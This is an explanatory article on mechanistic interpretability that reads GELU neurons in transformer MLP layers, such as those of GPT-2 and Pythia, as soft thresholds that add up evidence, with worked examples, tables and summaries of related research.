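# Reading GELU neurons in transformer MLP layers as soft thresholds on evidence

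## Neurons in a transformer's MLP layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP layer works on each position separately, passing the vector there through a wide layer of simple units called neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) estimates that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

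Mechanistic interpretability uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what the network computes. One simple proposal for MLP layers treats a neuron as a detector that adds up evidence for some property of the text, such as being in French, and responds once the total passes a soft threshold. Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the layer's arithmetic.

### One token's path through a block

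GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is still a standard model for interpretability researchers to study, has 12 blocks. At each position, the model turns the token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer cancels it.

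Take the word "bank" in "the river bank". Its vector starts out as a description of that token and its place in the sentence. The attention layer can then add material from "river". The MLP layer has only the one vector at "bank" to work with, but by now that vector can carry traces of both words. This is how a neuron that processes a single position can still respond to something about the whole passage. (Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, runs the two layers of a block side by side, so its MLP layers work from the stream as the previous block left it.)

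Before the MLP layer uses the vector, a step called LayerNorm rescales it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain g and a learned bias c to each coordinate:

LN(x) = g × (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + c

After training, g and c are constants. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way to fold them into the next layer, which is to multiply the layer's input weights by g and add the effect of c to its biases. The rest of LayerNorm then always outputs a vector of the same length, the square root of 768, or about 27.7. The MLP layer therefore receives the direction of the residual vector but not its size, and doubling every number in the stream would not change any neuron's response. For the same reason, a given amount of "French" in the stream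 counts as weaker evidence when the stream holds a lot of other material.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

The whole MLP layer fits on one line:

output = W_out GELU(W_in LN(x) + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream at one position. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, four times the stream's width of 768, so W_in is a 3,072 × 768 weight matrix and W_out is 768 × 3,072. The biases b_in and b_out are vectors of constants. The activation function is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The layer applies GELU to each neuron's input separately. The block then adds the layer's output to x.

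Matrix notation hides the individual neurons, but they are easy to recover. For neuron number i, let r_i be its row of W_in, b_i its entry in b_in, and w_i its column of W_out. Then:

z_i = r_i · LN(x) + b_i

a_i = GELU(z_i)

output = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_3072 w_3072 + b_out

The vector r_i is the neuron's read direction, and w_i is its write direction. The number z_i is the pre-activation, and a_i is the activation. A neuron fires when its activation is clearly positive, though studies use different cut-offs.

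This rewriting is exact. Each neuron contributes its write direction, scaled by its activation, and neurons in the same layer do not affect one another. A single neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,537 parameters (768 read weights, one bias and 768 write weights), which is few enough to study it in isolation.

Later layers, however, receive only the sum of these contributions. The 3,072 write directions share a space of 768 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to each other, and a later layer that reads one neuron's contribution will usually also pick up part of what neurons with overlapping directions wrote. The crowding gets worse with depth. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

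### Why a single neuron might mean something

The individual numbers in a list of 768 or 3,072 need not be meaningful on their own. Whether there is reason to expect them to be depends on what the network does to the list.

In the residual stream there is no such reason. Layers take information out of the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and put information back by adding the product of another. Suppose someone rotated the whole stream, so that every vector in it pointed somewhere new, and made the opposite rotation in every matrix that reads from it. The model's predictions would stay the same, while coordinate 412 would now hold a mixture of what many coordinates held before. Coordinate 412 therefore had no special claim to mean anything in the first place. (LayerNorm treats coordinates individually to a small extent, which makes the argument slightly inexact for GPT-2.)

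The hidden layer of the MLP is different, because GELU acts on each number separately. Consider two neurons with pre-activations 2 and −2. GELU turns these into about 1.95 and −0.05. If we instead rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get 2.83 and 0, apply GELU, and rotate back, the result is about 2.00 and −2.00. The second neuron now keeps nearly all of its value instead of ending up close to zero. Rotating the hidden layer therefore changes what the network computes, so its coordinates are not interchangeable with other directions. Interpretability researchers call a set of coordinates that the architecture makes special a privileged basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, say that MLP activations have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. They also warn that a privileged basis only makes it plausible that neurons line up with meaningful properties.

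Trained models depart from the theory in that some coordinates of their residual streams take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model of 200 million parameters. Removing LayerNorm's dependence on coordinates did not get rid of these outliers. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the outliers disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well. They provisionally attribute the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight. The outliers seem to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

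A 2024 study of universal neurons tested whether neurons in the hidden layer are arbitrary directions. It compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, checking over 100 million tokens of text whether a neuron in one model had a counterpart in the others that responded to the same tokens. The baseline was the same comparison after randomly rotating the layers. If neurons were arbitrary directions, the two comparisons should have given similar results. The correlation was more than 0.5 above the baseline for some neurons, but only for 1,253 of 98,304 in GPT-2 medium and about 4% in GPT-2 small. The neuron basis is therefore not arbitrary, although most neurons do not show this as strongly.

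### Features and how neurons carry them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without committing to any. The paper generally assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction, so a vector carrying several features is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

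A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee, Nanda and their co-authors found a neuron that responds to the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model fires on "prime factors" and also on "International Coven". Both labels depend on what counts as a single feature, and it is very hard to establish that a neuron is monosemantic, since it might also respond to something so rare that it hasn't appeared in any sample of text.

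The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors built toy networks that could pack five features into two dimensions, provided that each feature was rarely present. The five features can be pictured as arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, a readout along its own arrow gives 1, but a readout along either neighbouring arrow gives 0.31. This false signal is called interference. A bias of −0.31, followed by an activation function that cuts off negative values, removes the interference and leaves 0.69 for the feature that is present. A threshold can thus filter out noise from other features, apart from any role in weighing evidence.

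Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that a layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but that neurons can be polysemantic without there being more features than neurons. For example, two features could lie along the two diagonals of a two-neuron layer. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there would be no more features than neurons and no interference.

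Researchers test whether the rest of the model uses a neuron by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with a constant and seeing what changes. If ablating a supposed French neuron makes the model worse at predicting French but not English, the label has some causal support. The result can depend on the constant, which is 0 in zero ablation and the neuron's average over some reference text in mean ablation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, prefer the mean, arguing that 0 is an arbitrary value and that later layers may have come to rely on the average as a kind of hidden bias. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice. The choice of reference text matters in mean ablation, because whatever is constant across that text is preserved. For example, replacing a French neuron's activation with its average over French text leaves the French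 signal in place.

### The soft-threshold reading

In this interpretation, a neuron's read direction determines what counts as evidence. A feature raises the pre-activation if its direction points along the read direction and lowers it if it points against it. The bias, normally negative, sets how much evidence is needed to bring the pre-activation above zero. GELU leaves large positive pre-activations almost unchanged and shrinks strongly negative ones to nearly zero, with a gradual transition between them. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) derives this transition as the average output of a gate with a random threshold. The neuron then adds its write direction, scaled by the activation, to the residual stream. For example, if the bias is −3, a passage that supplies 5 units of evidence gives a pre-activation of 2 and an activation of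 about 1.95. A passage that supplies 1 unit gives a pre-activation of −2 and an activation of about −0.05, so the neuron adds almost nothing to the stream.

The universal neurons in GPT-2 have roughly the statistics that this picture predicts. They tend to have large negative biases compared with other neurons in their layer. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very high, as expected of a detector for something uncommon. The pre-activations of most of the remaining neurons are roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a rare event that activates them.

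One part of the statement needs correcting. The bias parameter is often only a small part of what holds a neuron down, as Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, shows. The normalised input to an MLP layer has an average over ordinary text, m, that is far from zero. If d is the departure from that average at a particular token, the pre-activation splits exactly into two parts:

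z_i = r_i · d + (r_i · m + b_i)

The part in brackets is the same for every token, so it is the neuron's effective bias. In the middle layers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model with GELU neurons, the term r_i · m was typically about 50 times as large as b_i. The same split gave similar results in GPT-2 medium and Pythia 1.4B.

Tuomi also intervened on Phi-2. At one layer, about 1% of activations normally exceed 0.5. Removing the stream's component along the average direction raised that to nearly 10%, whereas removing an equal amount along a random direction added less than 0.2 percentage points. This amends the soft-threshold reading more than it contradicts it, because a neuron still needs a fixed amount of evidence, whichever parameters set that amount. However, the threshold does depend on the kind of text. The average direction for code overlaps only partly with the one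 for prose (a cosine of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction), so the same neuron may need somewhat different amounts of evidence in a Python file and in a novel.

All of this applies directly to GPT-2 and Pythia, which use plain GELU neurons. (Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists GPT-2's activation function as "gelu_new", a close approximation to GELU.) Many newer models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons instead. These multiply two weighted sums of the input and can produce large outputs of either sign (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026, *GLUScope*).

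## Why GELU acts as a soft threshold

In GELU(z) = zΦ(z), the factor Φ(z) acts as a gate on the pre-activation z. It is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at or below z, so it rises from near 0 for very negative z, through 0.5 at z = 0, to near 1 for large positive z.

| z | Gate Φ(z) | GELU(z) | Slope of GELU at z |
|---|---|---|---|
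| −3 | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| −2 | 0.023 | −0.046 | −0.085 |
| −1 | 0.159 | −0.159 | −0.083 |
| −0.75 | 0.227 | −0.170 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 1.954 | 1.085 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 2.996 | 1.012 |

The last column comes from the derivative:

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z φ(z)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. The first term is the gate, and the second appears because a change in z also moves the gate. The slope is the change in activation per unit of added evidence. It is close to 0 when z is far below zero and close to 1 when z is far above zero. In between, it climbs to a peak of about 1.13 at z = 1.41, then falls back toward 1.

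Unlike a smoothed step, GELU dips below zero. Its lowest value is −0.170, near z = −0.75, and to the left of that point more evidence slightly lowers the output. The dip is a minor flaw in a simple detector, though trained models can use it. Its depth, 0.170, is also the largest gap between GELU and ReLU, the older activation function max(0, z). GELU lies below ReLU everywhere except at zero, where they meet.

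Φ has no simple formula, so software often uses an approximation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, the paper that introduced the function, give two:

GELU(z) ≈ z × sigmoid(1.702 z), where sigmoid(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

GELU(z) ≈ 0.5 z (1 + tanh(√(2/π) (z + 0.044715 z³)))

The first is off by at most about 0.02 and the second by at most about 0.0005. GPT-2 uses the second.

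### A gate with a random threshold

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not set out to build a threshold. They started from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Dropout multiplies a neuron's value by 0 or 1 without regard to what the value is. ReLU also multiplies by 0 or 1, but the sign of the input settles which. Hendrycks and Gimpel combined the two by multiplying z by a random number that equals 1 with probability Φ(z) and 0 otherwise. An input of 2 then survives 97.7% of the time and an input of −2 only 2.3% of the time. The average result is

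Φ(z) × z + (1 − Φ(z)) × 0 = z Φ(z)

"Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)" uses the normal distribution because the inputs to neurons tend to be roughly normal, especially in networks that standardise them during training. It also reports that networks with the random mask as their only nonlinearity reached competitive results on small tasks involving handwritten digits and speech sounds.

This derivation takes the survival probability Φ(z) as given. Rossi explains it with a threshold. Suppose that each time the neuron runs, it draws a threshold T from the standard normal distribution. If z is at least T, the neuron passes z on unchanged, and otherwise it outputs 0. By the definition of Φ, the probability that T falls at or below z is Φ(z), so

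average output = z × P(T ≤ z) + 0 × P(T > z) = z Φ(z) = GELU(z)

GELU equals this average exactly, including the dip below zero for negative inputs. When z is −1, the threshold falls below z 15.9% of the time, and the gate opens and outputs −1, so the average is −0.159. When z is −3, an open gate would output −3, but the gate opens only about once in 740 draws, so the average is about −0.004.

In this picture, an open gate passes on all of z, not just the amount by which z exceeds T. Rossi also considers passing on only the excess. The average excess is zΦ(z) + φ(z), which equals 0.399 when z is 0, so a neuron with no net evidence would still produce an output. Subtracting 0.399 everywhere fixes that but lowers the output for strongly negative inputs to −0.399, when it should be near 0. Rossi also trained small vision and language models with an activation that included this correction at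 first and phased it out during training. These models did worse than GELU models in all five experiments.

Other activation functions come from the same recipe with a different distribution for T:

| Threshold T | Gate | Resulting activation function |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 below zero, 1 above | ReLU |
| standard normal | Φ(z) | GELU |
| standard logistic | sigmoid(z) | SiLU, also called Swish |
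| uniform from −3 to 3 | straight ramp from 0 to 1 | hard swish |

The logistic distribution is also bell-shaped but wider, with a standard deviation of about 1.81, so SiLU has the softer threshold. At z = 2, SiLU's gate is 0.88, compared with 0.977 for GELU. Narrowing the logistic distribution by a factor of 1.702 brings it close to the normal, which is why the sigmoid approximation to GELU works.

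The exact shape of the distribution seems to matter little. Rossi tried a threshold distributed uniformly between −1.25 and 1.25, a range that matches GELU's curvature at zero. A small language model trained with this activation on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, reached a perplexity of 82.82, compared with 82.88 for GELU. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The width matters more. Hard swish, which has a wide threshold, gave the worst perplexity of the activations compared.

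In the same experiments, across three small language models with the narrower uniform threshold, between 79% and 95% of pre-activations fell inside the transition zone, where a neuron is partly open, and no more than 0.35% lay above it. This suggests that neurons are partly open much of the time, but the percentages may not carry over to GPT-2, because these models are tiny and use a substitute for GELU.

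The random threshold is only an interpretation. A trained GELU neuron always gives the same output for the same input. A network whose neurons did draw random thresholds would not match the GELU network even on average, because later layers are nonlinear, so their average output differs from their output on the average input. Φ(z) is also not the model's probability that a feature is present. If a French neuron has a pre-activation of 1, its gate is at 0.84, but this does not mean that the model assigns an 84% probability to the text being French. The derivation does not connect the threshold T to uncertainty about the text.

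### How bias and weight size set the threshold

The threshold always sits at z = 0, but z is already a weighted sum plus a bias. To see where the threshold falls in terms of the input, write the read direction as a length s times a direction u of length 1. Let p be the projection of the normalised input onto u, meaning how far the input extends along that direction. Then

z = s p + b

The gate is half open when z = 0, or p = −b/s. If we take the soft zone to be the range from z = −2 to z = 2, where the gate goes from about 2% to 98% open, the zone is 4/s wide in p. So the ratio of bias to weight length determines where the threshold is, and the weight length alone determines how sharp it is.

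In GPT-2 small the normalised input has length 27.7, so p can never exceed that. For a direction chosen at random, p would typically be around 1 in size. Take a neuron whose threshold is at p = 3. It could have s = 1 and b = −3, or s = 5 and b = −15:

| Projection p | Gate, s = 1 | Activation, s = 1 | Gate, s = 5 | Activation, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | −0.046 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.159 | −0.159 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
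| 2.8 | 0.421 | −0.084 | 0.159 | −0.159 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 0.579 | 0.116 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 5 | 0.977 | 1.954 | 1.000 | 10.000 |

With s = 1, the gate opens gradually as p goes from 1 to 5. With s = 5, it opens between p = 2.6 and p = 3.4, so the neuron is close to a hard switch. Some neurons in the early layers of language models, which combine large input weights with negative biases, are also close to hard switches.

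Increasing the weights without changing the bias would also have moved the threshold. With s = 5 and b still at −3, it would be at p = 0.6. For a neuron to become sharper at the same threshold, its bias must grow in proportion to its weights. Much of this may happen automatically. Tuomi found that most of the effective bias in Phi-2 comes from the read direction's overlap with the average input. That overlap grows in proportion to the read weights.

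The sharper neuron also has activations about five times as large. Dividing its write direction by 5 cancels this and leaves only the difference in sharpness. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) study that difference in *λ-GELU*, using the activation function zΦ(λz), where λ is at least 1. A neuron with this activation is identical to an ordinary GELU neuron with its read weights and bias multiplied by λ and its write weights divided by λ. As λ grows, the function approaches ReLU. The area between the soft gate Φ(λz) and a hard one is 2/(λ√(2π)), which is 0.80 at λ = 1 and 0.16 at λ = 5. A GELU network can therefore give one neuron a gentle threshold and another an almost hard one by adjusting the size of their weights.

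Pérez-Corral and colleagues let each layer learn its own λ, which sets how sharp the gate is. In GPT-2 trained on WikiText-2, the average λ ended at 1.00 or 1.24, depending on the starting values, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 in a small image classifier. This is only weak evidence that language models learn soft gates, because training can also sharpen individual neurons through their weights, whatever the value of λ.

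A second experiment is more informative. They replaced GELU with ReLU in trained models, without further training. Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points in convolutional and transformer image models, and they describe the damage to GPT-2's perplexity as severe, without giving a figure. GPT-2 trained with ReLU throughout reached a perplexity of 30.5, against 28.5 with GELU, so ReLU itself was not the main problem. The swap would have changed very little if almost every neuron had been far from its threshold, so the weights of a GELU model evidently depend on how GELU behaves near the threshold.

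### Why GELU neurons have a fixed scale

A ReLU neuron has a threshold but no adjustable sharpness. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains that one can therefore multiply a ReLU neuron's read weights and bias by c, divide its write weights by c, and leave the network's function unchanged. In the example above, at p = 4, a ReLU neuron would have an activation of 1 in the first version and 5 in the second. If the second version's write weights were divided by 5, both versions would add the same vector to the residual stream. The size of a ReLU neuron's activation is therefore partly arbitrary, and comparing it with another neuron's is of little use unless one also compares their write weights.

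GELU does not allow this. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, give a short argument from the function's curvature. Suppose that GELU(cz) = c GELU(z) for every z, with c not zero. Differentiating both sides twice gives

c² GELU″(cz) = c GELU″(z)

The second derivative of GELU at z = 0 is 2φ(0), or about 0.80. Because this is nonzero, c² must equal c, so c must be 1. The argument does not apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero and no second derivative there.

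*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) considers every invertible linear transformation of a layer's neurons, including those that mix neurons together. It identifies which ones, applied before the activation function, have the same effect as some linear transformation applied after it. For ReLU, these transformations can reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive factor, but for GELU they can only reorder them. GELU therefore gives a stricter version of the privileged basis, which fixes each neuron's scale as well as its direction.

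Multiplying GELU's input by c is not equivalent to multiplying its output by c, even though GELU approaches ReLU at both extremes. Godfrey and colleagues measured the difference for pre-activations that follow a standard normal distribution. For large c, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between GELU(cz) and c GELU(z) is about 0.127c. The typical size of c GELU(z) is about 0.65c, so the error is around a fifth of the signal.

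The size of a GELU neuron's pre-activation therefore carries information that a ReLU neuron's does not. The gate is effectively fully open at z = 5 but only 69% open at z = 0.5, and rescaling the neuron to turn one case into the other would change what it computes. However, a large pre-activation does not show that the neuron has a large effect on the model, because its contribution also depends on the length of its write direction.

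The difference also matters for fine-tuning. The (IA)³ method learns a multiplier for each neuron's activation. Li and colleagues point out that engineers can always absorb this multiplier into the write weights. They can also absorb it into the read weights and bias if it is non-negative in a ReLU network, but only if it is 0 or 1 in a GELU network.

A fixed scale does not mean that a network's function determines its neurons completely. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue changes that involve several neurons at once. With any activation function, for instance, one neuron can become two copies whose write directions add up to the original. Further possibilities arise when the activation function is the sum of a linear function and an even one, meaning one that gives the same value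 for z and −z. GELU has this form, because

GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z

Suppose three neurons share a write direction and have pre-activations u, v and −(u + v). Because these sum to zero, reversing the sign of all three leaves the neurons' combined output unchanged for every input. The neuron that appeared to detect u would then appear to detect −u. This requires an exact relationship among the weights, which is unlikely to arise by chance in a trained model. Still, even a complete description of what a layer computes would not always determine what each of its neurons detects.

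## How a neuron adds up evidence before the threshold

In the formula z_i = r_i · LN(x) + b_i, the residual stream x is a sum of what the embeddings, the attention heads and the earlier neurons wrote to it. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products with its parts, so the pre-activation splits into one term for each of these sources, plus the bias. These terms are the pieces of evidence that the neuron adds up.

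### One term per source

Write the stream at one position as

x = c_1 u_1 + c_2 u_2 + c_3 u_3 + …

Each u is a fixed vector, and each c is the amount of it in the stream. For an earlier neuron, u is its write direction and c is its activation. For the token and position embeddings, c is always 1. An attention head in GPT-2 small writes along 64 fixed directions, and we can keep their terms separate or add them into one term for the head.

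Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, carry this sum through LayerNorm and arrive at

z_i = (c_1 (r_i · u_1) + c_2 (r_i · u_2) + …) / σ + b_i

where σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream. (Here r_i and b_i include LayerNorm's gain and bias, and the numbers in each u average to zero.) A term can be positive or negative, so a source can also supply evidence against the property.

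A neuron that detects French might have a bias of −3. At the word "chat" in "le petit chat", the token embedding might contribute only 0.5, since "chat" is also an English word. An attention head that brings in information from "le" and "petit" might contribute 3.5, and an earlier neuron that responds to nouns after French articles might contribute 2. If everything else adds up to −1, the total evidence is 5. Adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 2, and GELU turns that into an activation of about 1.95.

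Real neurons have far more sources than this. A neuron in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small receives terms from 144 attention heads and 33,792 earlier neurons, and listing them all explains little unless most are negligible. Knittel and Pfister tested whether they are. For each neuron, they ranked the earlier neurons and attention directions by how much each one's term varies across ordinary text. This variance is (r_i · u)² times the variance of c/σ, so the ranking needs only the weights and one statistic per source. They kept the top-ranked sources and the embeddings and replaced each of the others with its average. This should roughly preserve the neuron's effective bias and remove only evidence that changes from token to token.

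They then checked whether the reconstructed pre-activation still separated tokens where the neuron fires (activation above 0.5) from tokens where it doesn't. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a firing token gets a higher value than a non-firing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 5% of the sources, AUROC stayed above 0.9 in most layers of four GPT-2 models and of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with gated neurons. With 25% of the sources picked at random, it was only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, ranking the sources by r_i · u alone worked nearly as well as the full ranking, so most of what a neuron depends on can be read from the weights.

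A neuron in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 sources, counting attention directions separately, so even 5% of them is about 2,150. But most are inactive at any one token. Knittel and Pfister estimate that if 5% of neurons are active and a neuron depends on 10% of its sources, only about 0.5% of earlier neurons matter to it at a given moment. For a neuron in that last layer, this would be about 170. Their results hardly changed when they silenced all but the most active 5% of earlier neurons. So a typical neuron in a late layer probably adds up dozens or hundreds of terms at a time, many fewer than its weights would allow but many more than the three in the French example.

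The selections also worked when Knittel and Pfister applied them to every neuron in every layer at once, so that errors could build up through the model. In GPT-2 small, choosing sources separately for each neuron worked clearly better than keeping the same high-variance sources for all neurons, until the share of sources kept fell to between 10% and 5%. This shows that the selected sources are enough to reproduce the neuron's behaviour, though a smaller set might also be enough.

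### LayerNorm's divisor

Every term in the split shares the divisor σ, which depends on the whole stream. Removing one source therefore also changes the size of all the other terms. If a source adds the vector v to the stream, and the standard deviation without it is σ′, then removing the source lowers the pre-activation by

(r_i · v)/σ + (r_i · (x − v)) × (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The part before the plus sign is the source's term in the split. The part after it comes from rescaling everything that remains, and it is zero only if σ stays the same.

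A source can affect the neuron through LayerNorm's σ even when the source's own term is zero. Suppose a neuron's read direction has length 1 and its bias is −9. The stream contains 10 units along the read direction and 40 units of unrelated material at right angles to it, for a total length of 41.2. LayerNorm scales this down to 27.7, which leaves 6.7 units of evidence and a pre-activation of −2.3, so the neuron is off. Removing half of the unrelated material raises the evidence to 12.4 and the pre-activation to 3.4, so the neuron fires, even though the removed material had a dot product of zero with its read direction. A single head or neuron is normally a much smaller part of the stream, so its effect on σ is smaller too.

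Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describe the usual workaround, called freezing LayerNorm, which treats σ as a constant. Knittel and Pfister also do this, taking σ from the unmodified run of the model. With σ frozen, the split describes exactly how a particular pre-activation came about, but it only approximates what would happen without a given source.

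The approximation can be poor. Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen estimate of each attention head's direct effect on GPT-2 small's output with the effect they measured by subtracting the head's contribution. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. They measured this at the final LayerNorm, just before the model's output, so the figure does not apply directly to the pre-activations of MLP neurons, but the same division causes the error in both places.

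Baroni and colleagues also replaced σ, LayerNorm's divisor, with a constant in one LayerNorm after another, training the model briefly after each step so that it could adjust. GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 3.08 on web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, so GPT-2 evidently does not need the varying divisor for much. In the modified model, the frozen estimate is exact and the pre-activation is a true sum. However, the extra training also changed the other weights, and the researchers advise caution in using the modified models as stand-ins for the originals.

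### Two cues and one threshold

With σ fixed, the simplest interesting case is a neuron with two cues, a and b, which are 1 when present and 0 when absent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1) in a post on how language models recall facts. Its output is positive only if both names are present. In the team's tests, single neurons mostly did not work this way on athletes' names. The table shows the output with GELU in place of ReLU, for three choices of weights and bias.

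| Cues present | GELU(a + b − 1) | GELU(4(a + b − 1.5)) | GELU(4(a + b − 0.5)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.84 | 1.95 | 6.00 |
| either one | 0 | −0.05 | 1.95 |
| none | −0.16 | about 0 | −0.05 |

GELU(a + b − 1) is a rough AND gate. It responds when both cues are present, but its output drops to −0.16 when neither is, because a pre-activation of −1 falls in GELU's dip. GELU(4(a + b − 1.5)) is a better one because it puts the threshold halfway between one cue and two and uses larger weights to sharpen it. Its output is close to zero for one cue or none.

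Moving the threshold to halfway between no cues and one lets either cue make the neuron fire on its own, as the last column shows. Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logical Activation Functions* that AND and OR need the same weights and differ only in the bias (−1.5 for AND and −0.5 for OR when both weights are 1). With more cues, the bias sets how many of them the neuron needs to fire.

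The OR neuron is not quite an OR gate, though, because it responds three times as strongly to both cues as to one. GELU has a floor but no ceiling, so evidence keeps counting after the neuron has crossed its threshold. Google DeepMind's team has a measure that brings this out, which it calls the non-linear excess:

output for both − output for a alone − output for b alone + output for neither

The excess is 0 for a neuron that only adds its inputs, 1 for a perfect AND gate and −1 for a perfect OR gate. It is 0.68 for GELU(a + b − 1) and 2.05 for both of the other neurons in the table, including the supposed OR. A single GELU neuron with positive weights can hardly have a negative excess, because GELU curves upward around the threshold and is nearly straight elsewhere.

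Real cues also vary in strength. If a is 2 and b is 0, then GELU(4(a + b − 1.5)) is again 1.95, so one cue at double strength produces the same output as two cues. Lowe and colleagues note that any weighted sum with a cut-off has this weakness. The neuron works as an AND gate only if neither cue can become strong enough to pass the threshold alone.

### Evidence as log-odds

For a detector that weighs uncertain cues, this kind of compensation is often what one wants, and probability theory says how large the weights should be. The odds of a property are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. A cue's likelihood ratio is how much more often the cue occurs when the property is present than when it is absent. By Bayes' rule, each independent cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

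log-odds after the cues = log-odds before + log(ratio of cue 1) + log(ratio of cue 2) + …

Alan Turing and I. J. Good combined evidence in this way at Bletchley Park while working to break the Enigma cipher, as Coppola recounts in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026). The formula has the same form as a pre-activation, with the prior log-odds as the bias and the logarithms of the likelihood ratios as the weights. Lowe and colleagues make the same comparison and add that a weighted sum can also give some sources more credence than others.

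Suppose that about one passage in a hundred is French, so the prior odds are 1:100, and that the neuron has two independent cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 50. The bias is then ln(1/100) = −4.61 and each weight is ln 50 = 3.91. GELU's gate Φ(z) is close to sigmoid(1.702z), and the sigmoid turns log-odds into a probability, so if we divide the bias and the weights by 1.702, the gate should come close to the probability that the passage is French.

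| Cues present | Odds | Log-odds | Probability | z (log-odds / 1.702) | Gate Φ(z) | GELU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1:100 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −2.71 | 0.003 | −0.01 |
| one | 1:2 | −0.69 | 0.33 | −0.41 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| two | 25:1 | 3.22 | 0.96 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 1.84 |

The gate is always within about 0.01 of the true probability, but the relative error can still be large for very unlikely properties. In the top row, for example, the gate is 0.003 while the true probability is 0.01. SiLU needs no rescaling because its gate is the sigmoid itself.

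The table counts a missing cue as no evidence for or against French. This is nearly correct for cues that are rare even in French text. If a word occurs in 5% of French passages and 0.1% of others, its likelihood ratio is 50, but its absence lowers the odds of French by only about 5%. For more common cues, adjusting the bias and the weights accounts for the evidence from their absence.

In this reading, the threshold at z = 0 is the point where the property is as likely as not. The neuron outputs the probability multiplied by the rescaled log-odds, so its output is close to the rescaled log-odds well above the threshold and close to zero well below it. Lowe and colleagues say that functions shaped like ReLU discard all the evidence that a feature is absent, which they consider unreasonable if pre-activations are log-odds. In the French example, a later layer could hardly distinguish a passage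 with a 1% chance of being French from one with a one-in-a-million chance.

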